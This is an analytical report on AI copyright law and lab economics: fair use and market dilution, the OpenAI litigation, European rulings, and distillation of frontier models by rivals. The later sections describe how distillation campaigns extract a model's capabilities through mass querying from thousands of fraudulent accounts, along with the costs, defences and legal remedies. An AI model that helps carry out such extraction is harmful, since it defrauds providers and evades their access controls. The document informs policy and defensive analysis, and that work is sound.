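The US Copyright Office endorsed the market dilution theory in May 2025, a month before Judge Chhabria did, in the third part of its report on AI. The Office thought that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied collection would often be transformative, though how transformative would depend on what the model did afterwards. The claim to fair use would be strong for a research model and weak for a model that produces work for the same audience as the books it was trained on. The Office also thought that knowingly using pirated copies should count against a lab but not decide the question by itself.

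On the fourth fair use factor, harm to the market, the US Copyright Office counted dilution alongside lost sales and lost licence fees. It conceded that this was "uncharted territory" but said the statute does not exclude harm from outputs that are not copies. It worried most about the speed and volume of AI output. Thousands of AI-generated romance novels could crowd out those written by people, and AI songs could take a growing share of the fixed pools from which streaming services pay musicians.

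A familiar fair use rule also helps the authors. Judges consider what would happen to the market if everyone did what the defendant did. A single novel makes almost no difference to a model, so a lab can always say that its competing output would exist without that book. Under the rule, that argument fails to settle the question, because judges consider the effect of every lab freely copying every novel.

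The main objection is that copyright has never protected authors from competition as such. A new detective novel does not infringe earlier ones merely by taking sales from them. The theory seems to let an author suppress a genre of lawful books by objecting to how a machine learned to write them. The Justice Department made this objection in its September 2026 filing supporting OpenAI's position. It used the example of the essayist Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. The department argued that if learning and writing were a single use, she would have owed Hemingway for everything she published, according to Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case*.

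The Didion example is less damaging to Chhabria's argument than it looks, because his concern was the number of competing works that one product makes possible, and Didion wrote at the pace of a person. But scale alone does not explain why lawful competition should become a legal harm. Sag calls dilution a speculative, collective injury and thinks the rights of individual authors are a poor tool for addressing it. If AI novels halved novelists' incomes, the loss would fall on novelists whether or not a lab had trained on their books, but only those whose books had been used could sue.

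Much of the disagreement is about whether training and output are one use or two. The Justice Department treats them separately. On that view, training reveals nothing to the public, so it cannot replace a book, and an output harms an author only if it is similar enough to the author's work to infringe. Chhabria treated training as a step towards the outputs, because companies train models to produce them. *Ross* gives his approach some support, because the Third Circuit also judged the training by the resulting product. But the harm in that case was much narrower than competition across a whole genre, because Ross's product replaced Westlaw, whose headnotes Ross had copied.

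The dilution theory still has little legal support, so it is better understood as a risk to the labs than as a rule. Chhabria's discussion of it was not necessary to his decision, and the Justice Department complained that he had adopted it without briefing from the parties or any supporting precedent. Courts do not have to follow the Copyright Office's report, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes without deferring to agencies.

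If judges accept dilution, some uses of a model will be easier to defend than others. A music generator that sells background tracks is exposed because its tracks compete in the same market as the music it was trained on. A lab that earns most of its money from programming tools could argue that it takes little from novelists, though the same model will also write a novel for anyone who asks. AI-generated works could dilute the market even if many of them have no copyright, since readers and advertisers rarely check who owns what they are using.

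### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan will probably rule next. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined a dozen such cases into one proceeding before Stein, *In re OpenAI*. The other plaintiffs include the Daily News, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and the publisher Ziff Davis. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

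In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial. As of early September, the court had not set a hearing date. Reply briefs were due on 6 November, and that day Stein approved the filing of 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from people and organisations outside the case (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from the works rather than reproduce them. The publishers call the training unlicensed copying that produces competing products. Stein's decision will be the first on this question in the Second Circuit and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims, according to Sag's *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* (2026).

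The plaintiffs have some advantages that the authors in San Francisco lacked. The Times attached to its complaint a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles almost word for word, whereas Bartz alleged no copied outputs and Kadrey could show very little. OpenAI says the Times needed a great many attempts and misleading prompts to get them. Sag thinks judges should look at what a model does under realistic conditions, which would help OpenAI if he is right about the law and ordinary users almost never see such copies.

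New York precedent helps both sides. In 2015 the Second Circuit let Google scan millions of library books for a search engine that showed only snippets, and OpenAI can argue that training also extracts information without giving readers the books. In 2018 the same court ruled against TVEyes, which let clients search and watch clips of television news. It found the service somewhat transformative but not fair use, because TVEyes was taking a market that belonged to Fox News. The Copyright Alliance also relies on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. The photograph behind the portrait could have illustrated the same article, so the two works served much the same purpose. Warhol's new style was not enough to make the use fair.

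Stein will also have to decide how to treat pirated sources. The Copyright Alliance says that knowingly using them should weigh heavily against OpenAI. Sag would consider them only as part of the market harm, whereas Alsup treated them as a separate use. Under Alsup's approach, a lab can be liable for its downloads even when its training is lawful.

Two other cases in California raise similar questions. Music publishers including Universal and Concord sued Anthropic in 2023 over song lyrics. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused to bar Anthropic from training on the lyrics while the case continued. The publishers said they were losing licensing income, but she answered that this assumed they were entitled to it, which was the point in dispute. She did not decide fair use. In the *Mosaic* case, authors sued the data company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML, which had trained models on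 a collection of pirated books. Neither Sag nor the Copyright Alliance cited a fair use ruling from either case in their briefs of October 2026, though both would have had good reason to if one existed.

### Europe

The European Union has no general fair use defence, but a 2019 directive allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, for any purpose if the person doing it has lawful access. Owners can opt out, except from mining by universities and similar bodies for scientific research. For works online, the opt-out must be machine-readable, such as a line in the file that tells web crawlers which pages to skip. Once an owner opts out, a commercial lab needs permission. Owners who don't opt out get nothing, so the rule favours large publishers with technical staff over individual writers who have never heard of it.

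The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. Revera notes that the duty applies to any model sold in the EU, wherever the company trained it.

European courts disagree about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it learned from. The photo-licensing company Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. It still argued that the model was itself an infringing copy, which Stability had imported. On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument because the model's parameters did not store Getty's photographs.

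A week later a Munich court ruled the other way in a case about song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT would return close copies of the lyrics to nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The judges concluded that the model's parameters contained reproductions of the lyrics, even though nobody could find them there as readable text. They reasoned that the mining exception covers copies made to analyse a work, and that memorising a song goes beyond analysis. They also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the outputs.

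The rulings conflict partly because the evidence differed. GEMA could show that the model reproduced the lyrics, while Getty dropped its copyright claim over outputs before its trial ended. Both were first-instance decisions, which higher courts can overturn. The Munich reasoning would cost a lab more, because blocking lyrics in ChatGPT's answers would not remove them from the parameters. OpenAI would have to license the songs or train a model that had not memorised them.

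## The view that labs can profit without owning outputs

There is a strong economic argument that the human authorship rule costs the labs very little. Many customers will pay a lab the same amount to make a text, picture or program whether or not the law stops others from copying it. The argument rests on research, much of it decades older than generative AI, into how companies profit from ideas that others can copy.

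### Why information is hard to sell

Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), treated invention as the production of information. He thought a competitive market would produce too little of it, partly because information is hard to sell. It can cost a great deal to discover and almost nothing to pass on, so the first buyer can reproduce it and undercut the seller. Buyers also cannot tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free.

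Arrow expected the law to solve only part of this problem. A firm that uses its information reveals some of it, employees take knowledge with them to new jobs, and it is hard to define the boundary between similar items of information. A firm can instead keep the information to itself and use it to raise its own profits. Arrow considered this wasteful, because information that already exists does the most good when everyone can use it. He added that the owner may not be best able to exploit the information.

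A frontier lab that sells access to a closed model has taken Arrow's alternative by keeping the model's weights secret and selling answers. The answers are information too, and they don't stay secret once sold. But a stock photo agency pays for a photograph once and sells it hundreds of times, so free copies would ruin its business, while a lab makes a new answer for each request and charges for each one, or for a subscription that covers them all. If a customer posts a summary of last week's sales meeting online, the lab loses nothing, because nobody else was going to order that summary.

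Arrow's point about buyers is also less of a problem for a lab. He suggested that people would judge new information by the average value of similar information in the past, and subscribers decide whether to renew a $20 subscription in roughly the same way.

A website could collect answers that are useful to many people, such as a clear explanation of a tax form, and give them away. Copyright would do little to prevent this, because it does not cover facts or advice.

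### Who profits when others can copy

In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his 1986 article, David Teece asked why the company that invents a successful product so often loses out to someone else. One of his main examples is the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the United States in 1973. EMI lost its lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth year. In 1979, its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI into a rescue by another company, Thorn.

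Teece's explanation begins with how easily others can copy an innovation, which depends on both the technology and the law. Coca-Cola can sell its drink and keep the formula secret. The simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best use of limited resources, is almost impossible to protect. Know-how that engineers have to demonstrate in person is harder to copy than written instructions. EMI's scanner was easy to copy because competitors could take one apart and reproduce its essential features.

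The next question is whether the industry has a dominant design, a basic form that most later products follow, as airliners followed the Douglas DC-3. Until one emerges, companies compete over what the product should be, and a later company that improves on the pioneer's version may set the standard. Once the design settles, companies compete on price, and large-scale production matters much more.

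At that stage, profits depend on who controls the complementary assets, the other things a company needs to sell the innovation. Some are generic, such as factories that can make almost any running shoe, and an innovator can hire these from many suppliers. Others are specialised, such as the repair shops Mazda needed when it introduced a car with a rotary engine. If the innovation is easy to copy and the specialised assets are scarce, their owners can take most of the profit, or in extreme cases all of it.

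Hospitals that bought CAT scanners needed a lot of training and servicing. EMI could not provide enough of either, but General Electric and Technicare already sold and supported medical equipment. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. EMI won some of its patent cases and kept collecting royalties, but most of the profit went to other companies.

Firm legal protection would have given EMI time to build a service network. A company that already has one can often manage without that protection, and this is the part of Teece's argument that favours the labs.

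### What manufacturers rely on

Two surveys of US manufacturers measured how much companies depend on legal rights. For the first, known as the Yale survey, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, collected answers from 650 research executives in 130 lines of business. The executives rated several ways of protecting an innovation from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). They described what was typical in their industry, so they did not have to reveal their own company's practices. These were the average scores:

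| Method | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Patents, to earn royalties | 3.31 | 3.75 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Lead time (being first) | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Learning faster than rivals | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service | 4.55 | 5.59 |

Being first, learning quickly and serving customers well were all clearly more effective than patents. Secrecy was more effective than patents for processes, which a company can hide inside its factory, but not for products, which it has to sell to customers.

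Drugs were the main exception. Executives rated product patents 6.5 for drugs and 3.4 for computers. Of the eighteen industries with the most responses, drugs was the only one where a majority rated product patents above every alternative. Levin and colleagues thought this was because a company can easily show that a rival's molecule is identical to its own, while it is much harder to prove that parts of two complicated machines do the same work in the same way.

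Cohen, Nelson and Walsh carried out the second survey from Carnegie Mellon University in 1994 and reported it in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000). They asked 1,478 industrial research laboratories for what share of their innovations each method had been effective. For new products, the averages were about 53% for lead time, 51% for secrecy and 35% for patents. Other legal tools, including copyright, came last at about 21%. Manufacturers had come to rely on secrecy for products much more than they had at the time of the Yale survey.

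Neither survey fits an AI lab closely. Both covered manufacturing, and their legal questions were mostly about patents. The Yale sample also left out companies that were not publicly traded, and Levin and colleagues warned that start-ups may depend more on patents because they lack a sales force. The results are better evidence of how a lab might protect its technology than of how a novelist could manage without copyright.

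A lab can hide how its product works more easily than the manufacturers could. A competitor can buy a pump and take it apart. People who use ChatGPT or Claude see the answers but not the weights or training methods, although a rival can learn something by training its own model on those answers.

### What a frontier lab controls

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025) applied Teece's ideas to generative AI in *Old Moats for New Models*. They expected a few large firms to dominate because those firms control the complementary assets.

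Azoulay and colleagues gave a mixed answer on how easily rivals can copy a model. Patents offer little protection, partly because Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Labs can keep their weights and training data secret, and their engineers learn a good deal by trial and error that textbooks don't cover. But Azoulay and colleagues doubted that secrecy would keep rivals out for long, since engineers change jobs and models leak. They tentatively treated the transformer as a dominant design. If that is right, Teece's framework implies that the advantage has already shifted to companies with scale.

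They listed six complementary assets: computing power, the ability to run a model reliably for many users, safety and governance work, a role in developing benchmarks, access to training data that isn't public, and user feedback that helps a lab improve its model. None of these depends on copyright in outputs. Someone who could freely copy a large collection of ChatGPT's answers would still lack customers, as well as the computers and staff needed to answer new questions.

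A leak in 2023 gave a rough test of how much control over the technology matters. A week after Meta began taking requests for access to its Llama model, the weights appeared on the web forum 4chan. By the end of that year, 30% of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants. Customers still adopted the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in large numbers. Meta lost control of the model itself, which is much worse than having no rights in its outputs. But the case is weak evidence of how a leading lab would cope with a leak, because the strongest models of the time stayed secret.

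More recent figures also suggest that customers pay for something other than rights in outputs. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, citing a Mozilla report, says open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4% of the money. By those figures, customers pay roughly twelve times as much for the same amount of work from a closed model. The human authorship rule treats the outputs of both kinds of model alike, so it cannot explain the gap. Better quality, easier setup and customer support are more likely reasons. The figures also show that models anyone can run bring in little money, so a lab still has good reason to guard its weights.

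Teece's framework also gives the labs reason to worry, because other companies may own the scarcest assets. OpenAI depends on Microsoft for much of its computing power, and Anthropic makes many of its sales through cloud companies that also compete with it. Teece described small computer companies in the 1980s that struggled to get shelf space because retailers controlled access to customers. A lab that rents its data centres could build the best model and still lose much of the profit to its suppliers, even if it owned the copyright in its outputs.

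### What customers get instead of copyright

A lab that doesn't need to own outputs can let customers own them. Under both its services agreement with business customers and its *Business terms*, OpenAI accepts that, as between the two of them, the customer owns all output. It also transfers its own rights in the output, "if any", to the customer, without promising that it has any. OpenAI therefore cannot later claim a customer's advertising slogan, but a competitor outside the contract can copy the slogan if a person contributed too little to it for copyright to protect it.

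The clause could have more effect in Britain, where a court might treat the model's developer as the author of a computer-generated work. OpenAI would then have a copyright to pass on.

Even then, the customer might not have anything exclusive. OpenAI's *Education terms* state that output may not be unique and that other users may receive something similar. Two bakeries that each ask for a logo with a smiling loaf could get nearly identical designs without either copying the other.

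OpenAI earns its money from its services and keeps ownership of them. Its business terms, in a copy from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' contracts, give the customer "only a limited right to use the Services". Teece described a similar arrangement in the petrochemical industry, where a company that licenses a production process can also supply the catalyst. The buyer cannot learn how to make the catalyst by analysing it, so the supplier can cut off a buyer who breaks the contract and perhaps force the plant to close. A lab can also cut off a customer, but this gives it less power because switching to another lab's model is usually easier than redesigning a chemical plant.

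Customers also face the opposite risk, that an output copies someone else's work. OpenAI takes on some of this risk through an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's legal losses. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the indemnity protects developers who connect their software to its models if a third party claims that using or distributing the output infringes its rights. It doesn't protect customers who knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe. ConductAtlas's record of the terms also lists exceptions for customers who disable or ignore relevant safeguards and for trademark claims over output used in trade.

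Many businesses will care more about an indemnity, which lets them use material with less worry about other people's copyrights, than about a copyright, which lets them stop others from copying it. An insurer that drafts letters with a model has no reason to mind if someone copies them, but a lawsuit over their wording would be expensive. An indemnity is worth more from a company with enough money to honor it, which gives the richest labs another advantage that doesn't depend on owning outputs.

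### Buyers who need exclusive rights

An indemnity is not much use to a company that earns its money by selling copies. A film studio makes money because others may not distribute its films. A game maker wants to stop competitors from taking its characters, and some software companies sell programs that customers install on their own machines. If a model's output has no copyright, these companies can't use copyright to stop others from copying it, so they may pay less for the model or use it less.

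How much revenue labs give up depends on the job. Suppose a game studio could save $200,000 by generating the scenery for a new game but expects to lose $50,000 in sales because others reuse it. The studio would pay a lab up to $150,000 for the work. For the game's hero, the studio might save $20,000 but lose $1 million to copycat games and unlicensed toys. It would then pay an artist to draw the hero, and the lab would get nothing.

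Buyers can limit these losses by combining a model's work with their own. If a film had a human scriptwriter, director and editor, copying all of it would infringe copyright even if a model had made the backgrounds. The human contributions to the comic *Zarya of the Dawn* are protected in the same way. Thousands of US registrations of works containing AI material suggest that many creators accept this partial protection.

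Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* gives some direct evidence of what buyers do when they use AI to write software. It reports that companies that have taken up vibe coding, in which a person describes a program and a model writes it, document what their engineers contribute, keep people involved in high-value projects and rely more on trade secrets.

The records should help a company register its code. Trade secrecy suits software that stays on its owner's servers, much as it suited the processes in the Yale survey.

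Companies are adapting to the rule by keeping people on their most valuable projects, but they are still buying the tools. An engineer who directs a model and rewrites its work may use it more heavily than someone who accepts the first draft. Keeping people on these projects therefore doesn't necessarily limit use as the objection predicts, or reduce the labs' sales where code is worth the most. It is unclear whether the labs could charge these companies more if the code had full copyright.

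The labs' sales also suggest that the human authorship rule has not put off many business customers. Anthropic's revenue, most of which comes from businesses, grew by almost half in the third quarter of 2026, months after the Supreme Court left the rule in place. Revenue might have grown even faster if customers could own the copyright in everything a model makes for them, but there is no sign that companies are staying away because they cannot.

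Film studios have fewer ways than software companies to profit from outputs they don't own. Teece noted that trade secrecy works only when a company can sell a product and still hide the technology behind it, and a studio can't hide the footage it sells. If a studio generated long stretches of a film without much human work, others could reuse that footage, though not the script or any characters that people had created. Studios therefore have good reason to use models only for storyboards, drafts and shots that an artist will rework. The lack of copyright is a bigger problem for a company such as Midjourney, which mainly sells pictures, than for a frontier lab that earns most of its money from programming and office work.

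## The view that weak ownership lets rivals copy a lab's work

A single answer from ChatGPT or Claude is usually worth little to anyone except the person who asked for it. A lab loses nothing, for example, when one bakery copies a logo that the lab's model made for another. But several million answers are worth a lot to a competitor, which can use them to train a cheaper model that does the same job. The lab could lose a great deal as a result, which is the main reason to think that weak ownership threatens labs' revenue.

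### How distillation works

Engineers call this kind of training distillation. The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student.

A developer starts with a student model that already reads and writes competently, often an open-weight one. The developer sends the teacher model many questions, such as programming tasks or maths problems, and saves the answers. It then trains the student to predict those answers token by token, as with any other text, until the student tends to respond as the teacher did. The developer never sees the teacher's weights, but it gets good worked examples that would otherwise be expensive because skilled people would have to write or check them.

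Labs routinely train smaller models on the outputs of their own larger ones, a technique called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic called it a legitimate way for labs to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models. Outsiders can also distill a lab's models. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained one of Meta's Llama models on answers from an OpenAI model, and the result, Alpaca, behaved much like ChatGPT at a fraction of the size.

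Suppose a lab spends $2 billion developing a model, expects to sell 200 trillion tokens and pays $3 in computing costs for each million. It has to charge $13 per million to break even. A rival that reaches the same quality for $100 million, partly by training on the lab's answers, breaks even at $3.50 with the same sales and computing costs. If customers can't tell the two models apart, the lab never recovers its $2 billion, and its investors may not pay for the next model. Arrow worried that the first buyer of information could reproduce it and undercut the seller, and in this case his worry applies to the lab's whole product.

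### The accusations

OpenAI began raising the issue privately soon after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026, it sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American labs. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models for distillation.

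Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it made a larger accusation against Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and technology company, involving more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Google and xAI have made similar complaints, according to congressional testimony by Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute.

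Buying that many answers would not cost much. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges had contained 500 tokens of question and 2,000 of answer, they would have cost about $1.2 million in total at the list price of Claude Opus 5.5. Even if they had been ten times as long, they would have cost about $12 million. Anthropic spends hundreds of times as much on compute in a single quarter.

The US government has taken the labs' side. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, published a memo condemning foreign distillation campaigns and promising to share intelligence with the labs. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of running such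 campaigns. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the data obtained through distillation.

Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with model release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1 first came out. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain some of the discrepancy, but not the stated dates. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download. These problems don't disprove the main accusation,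 which rests partly on account records that only the labs and the agencies have seen, but they are a reason to treat the details with care.

The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo, The News International reported. DeepSeek had partly answered the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though its base model had trained on web pages that contained AI-written text. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times by the time Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime,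 who said that distillation is common across the industry and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" it had climbed itself.

### Why copyright is little help

To sue a distiller for copyright infringement, a lab would need to own the model outputs the distiller copied, and it almost certainly doesn't. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, make this argument in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). If anyone owns a model's answer, it is probably the user.

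Owning its models' outputs would only partly protect a lab from copying by rivals. Copyright does not cover much of what a student model learns from those outputs, such as facts, the steps for solving an equation and the habit of testing a program before declaring it finished.

Still, labs do lose something by not owning copyright in their models' answers. If they owned it, a distiller that copied whole answers to train a direct competitor would be doing something close to what Ross did with Westlaw's headnotes, which the Third Circuit held was not fair use. A lab could also claim statutory damages for any answers it had registered in time. But no reform under serious discussion in the United States would give labs this copyright. Courts that are generous to AI-assisted work, such as the Beijing Internet Court, give the copyright to the user. Giving it to the lab would alarm the business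 customers who expect to own what they pay for.

### Contracts that ban competing models

Labs rely on their terms of use instead of copyright. Henderson and Lemley quote OpenAI's terms, which forbid customers to use output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had similar bans when the two compared the terms in 2024. Meta put one in its licence for Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3.1 and asked developers to put "Llama" in the names of models they built from it.

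Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce these bans. When they wrote in December 2024, no developer had sought money or a court order from anyone who broke one. A contract also binds only the people who agree to it, so if a customer posts ten thousand of Claude's answers on a public website, a competitor who downloads them has promised Anthropic nothing. Antitrust law is another obstacle. A company can usually choose its customers, but courts are more suspicious when it requires them not to compete with it.

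The deeper legal problem is preemption, the rule that federal copyright law can override a contract. Congress decided which works to protect and left the rest free to copy. If a website could forbid copying through its terms of use, it could give itself a private copyright in material Congress meant to leave free.

Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract that restricts copying. In 1996 the Seventh Circuit enforced the licence on a disc of telephone listings, although copyright did not protect the listings, because a contract affects only the people who make it. Many courts have followed that decision. In 2022 the Second Circuit ruled against the lyrics site Genius, which had sued Google for copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the songs, and the judges held that its terms of use were in effect an attempt to control copying, which is a matter for copyright law.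 Henderson and Lemley think distillation is almost exactly the same situation.

In 2024 Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, went further. X, formerly Twitter, had sued the company Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts. Alsup held that X's terms conflicted with the purposes of copyright law, partly because they would have stopped people from making fair use of the posts. The law professor Guy Rub praised him for asking the right question in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a post on Eric Goldman's law blog. The law firm Skadden (2024) pointed out that X held only a non-exclusive licence to the posts and might have done better if it had owned them. This doesn't help a lab, which has even less claim to its answers than X had to its users' posts.

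A more recent ruling is better for the labs, although it went against one of them. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for collecting Reddit users' posts to train Claude, relying on its user agreement rather than copyright. Anthropic argued that copyright law displaced these claims, so a federal court should hear them. On 30 March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to a California state court. Reddit's agreement restricted how people could access the site as well as what they could copy. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) notes that she also relied on Reddit's allegation that Anthropic had got around its technical safeguards.

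A lab suing over thousands of fraudulent accounts could make the same kind of argument, because lying to gain access is a different act from copying. The ruling would help much less against a customer that signed up under its own name, paid its bills and then trained a model on the answers. The lab could object only to how that customer used the text, and the Second Circuit rejected that kind of claim.

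A lab that proved breach of contract would still have to prove its losses, because contract law has no equivalent of statutory damages. It would need to separate the customers who left because the rival's model had learned from the lab's outputs from those who would have left anyway.

### Secrecy, account bans and export rules

Trade secret law covers a lab's weights and training methods, but it allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it functions. Henderson and Lemley think it is unclear whether distillation counts as reverse engineering. A lab's best reply is that federal law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, so a company that opened accounts under false names can't claim to have studied the product honestly. The lab would still have to identify the secret, which is difficult when it sells its model's answers to the public.

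Labs can protect a model's reasoning more easily than its final answers, because they can hide the reasoning. A worked solution teaches a student far more than a bare answer does, so labs often show customers only a summary of how the model worked through a problem. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic added further limits on extracting this text. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest customers to check how the model reached its conclusion. The final answers remain visible and can still be used as training examples.

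Labs also close accounts. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned from regions where it doesn't offer its services, such as China, wherever those companies are based. Closing an account stops further copying, but the lab can't recover the answers it has already sent. The September advisory recommends that labs subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. That could work, but a lab that wrongly suspected a customer would be selling them a worse product without telling them.

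Export controls do not currently cover distillation. They can stop a company from shipping advanced chips to China or sending a model's weights there, but Kevin Wolf, a former US export official, said that sending a model questions over the internet "is not exporting the model" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*). The Remote Access Security Act, which was in committee in June, would extend the controls to some uses of American technology through the cloud. Another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, targets distillation. Hansen (2026, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*) wants Congress to pass it and the government to put the accused labs on the Entity List, which would restrict American exports to them. A milder proposal from October would have the US standards agency advise companies on defending themselves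 (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

By mid-October the government had not put any of the companies on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called for penalizing illicit extraction. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

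Restrictions can also hurt the labs they are supposed to protect. In June 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from offering its Mythos and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals. Gordon (2026) thought open models, including Chinese ones, might benefit most (*Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). A customer in Germany who can't buy Claude may well download a competing model.

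### The symmetry objection

Many people find the labs' complaint hard to take seriously. The labs trained their models on billions of web pages, mostly without asking, and defend this in court as fair use, yet they forbid others to learn from what those models write. When Anthropic accused the three Chinese companies in February, Fortune (2026) reported the accusation alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Henderson and Lemley call the labs' position an "uncomfortable asymmetry" and add that the labs are asserting control over text with a weaker claim to protection than the books and articles they used.

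The labs can reply that breaking a contract and infringing a copyright are different wrongs. A person may learn from any book they have bought, but may not use a forged membership card to get into a private library, whoever wrote the books. Judge Thompson drew a similar distinction when she described Reddit's contractual rights as "distinct from rights granted by copyright law" (quoted by the law firm Crowell & Moring, 2026).

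This is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy over fake accounts, but it may also work against the labs, because websites have terms of use too. If contracts matter as much as the reply assumes, then Reddit has a serious case against Anthropic, and so may other sites whose terms forbade scraping. Anthropic argued the opposite in the Reddit case, saying the contract claims were not "qualitatively different" from copyright, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shifts Reddit’s AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025). A company accused of distilling Claude could make almost the same argument.

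The reply also doesn't justify the ban on competing models. It explains why a company shouldn't lie to get access, but not why an honest, paying customer should have to promise never to train a model on what it bought. The better defence of the ban is the economic one that publishers also make for their books. Without the ban, the lab might not earn enough to build the next model.

### How fast rivals catch up, and why

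Rivals do catch up quickly. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. R1 had similar scores on many maths and programming tests and cost $2.19 per million output tokens, against $60 for o1. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average gap at about three months. The House committee's November 2026 report cites near-frontier performance and low cost as reasons American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models.

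Prices for a given level of ability have fallen even faster. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge. It fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a more than 280-fold drop.

Copying can't explain all of the fall in prices. The 7-cent model was Google's, so a leading American lab had cut the price itself. Over the same period, chips improved, engineers found ways to run models with less computation, and labs distilled their own large models into small ones. Even if a lab stopped every outsider from training on its answers, it would still have to compete with other labs' cheap models.

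R1 is a mixed case. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning text from the start, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it. DeepSeek's published method relied heavily on rewarding the model for solving problems with checkable answers, and other researchers have since used similar methods successfully. But DeepSeek could have developed that method and still saved time and money by training on answers from other companies' models. Just Security argues that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", which is probably right but leaves open how much engineering and copying each contributed.

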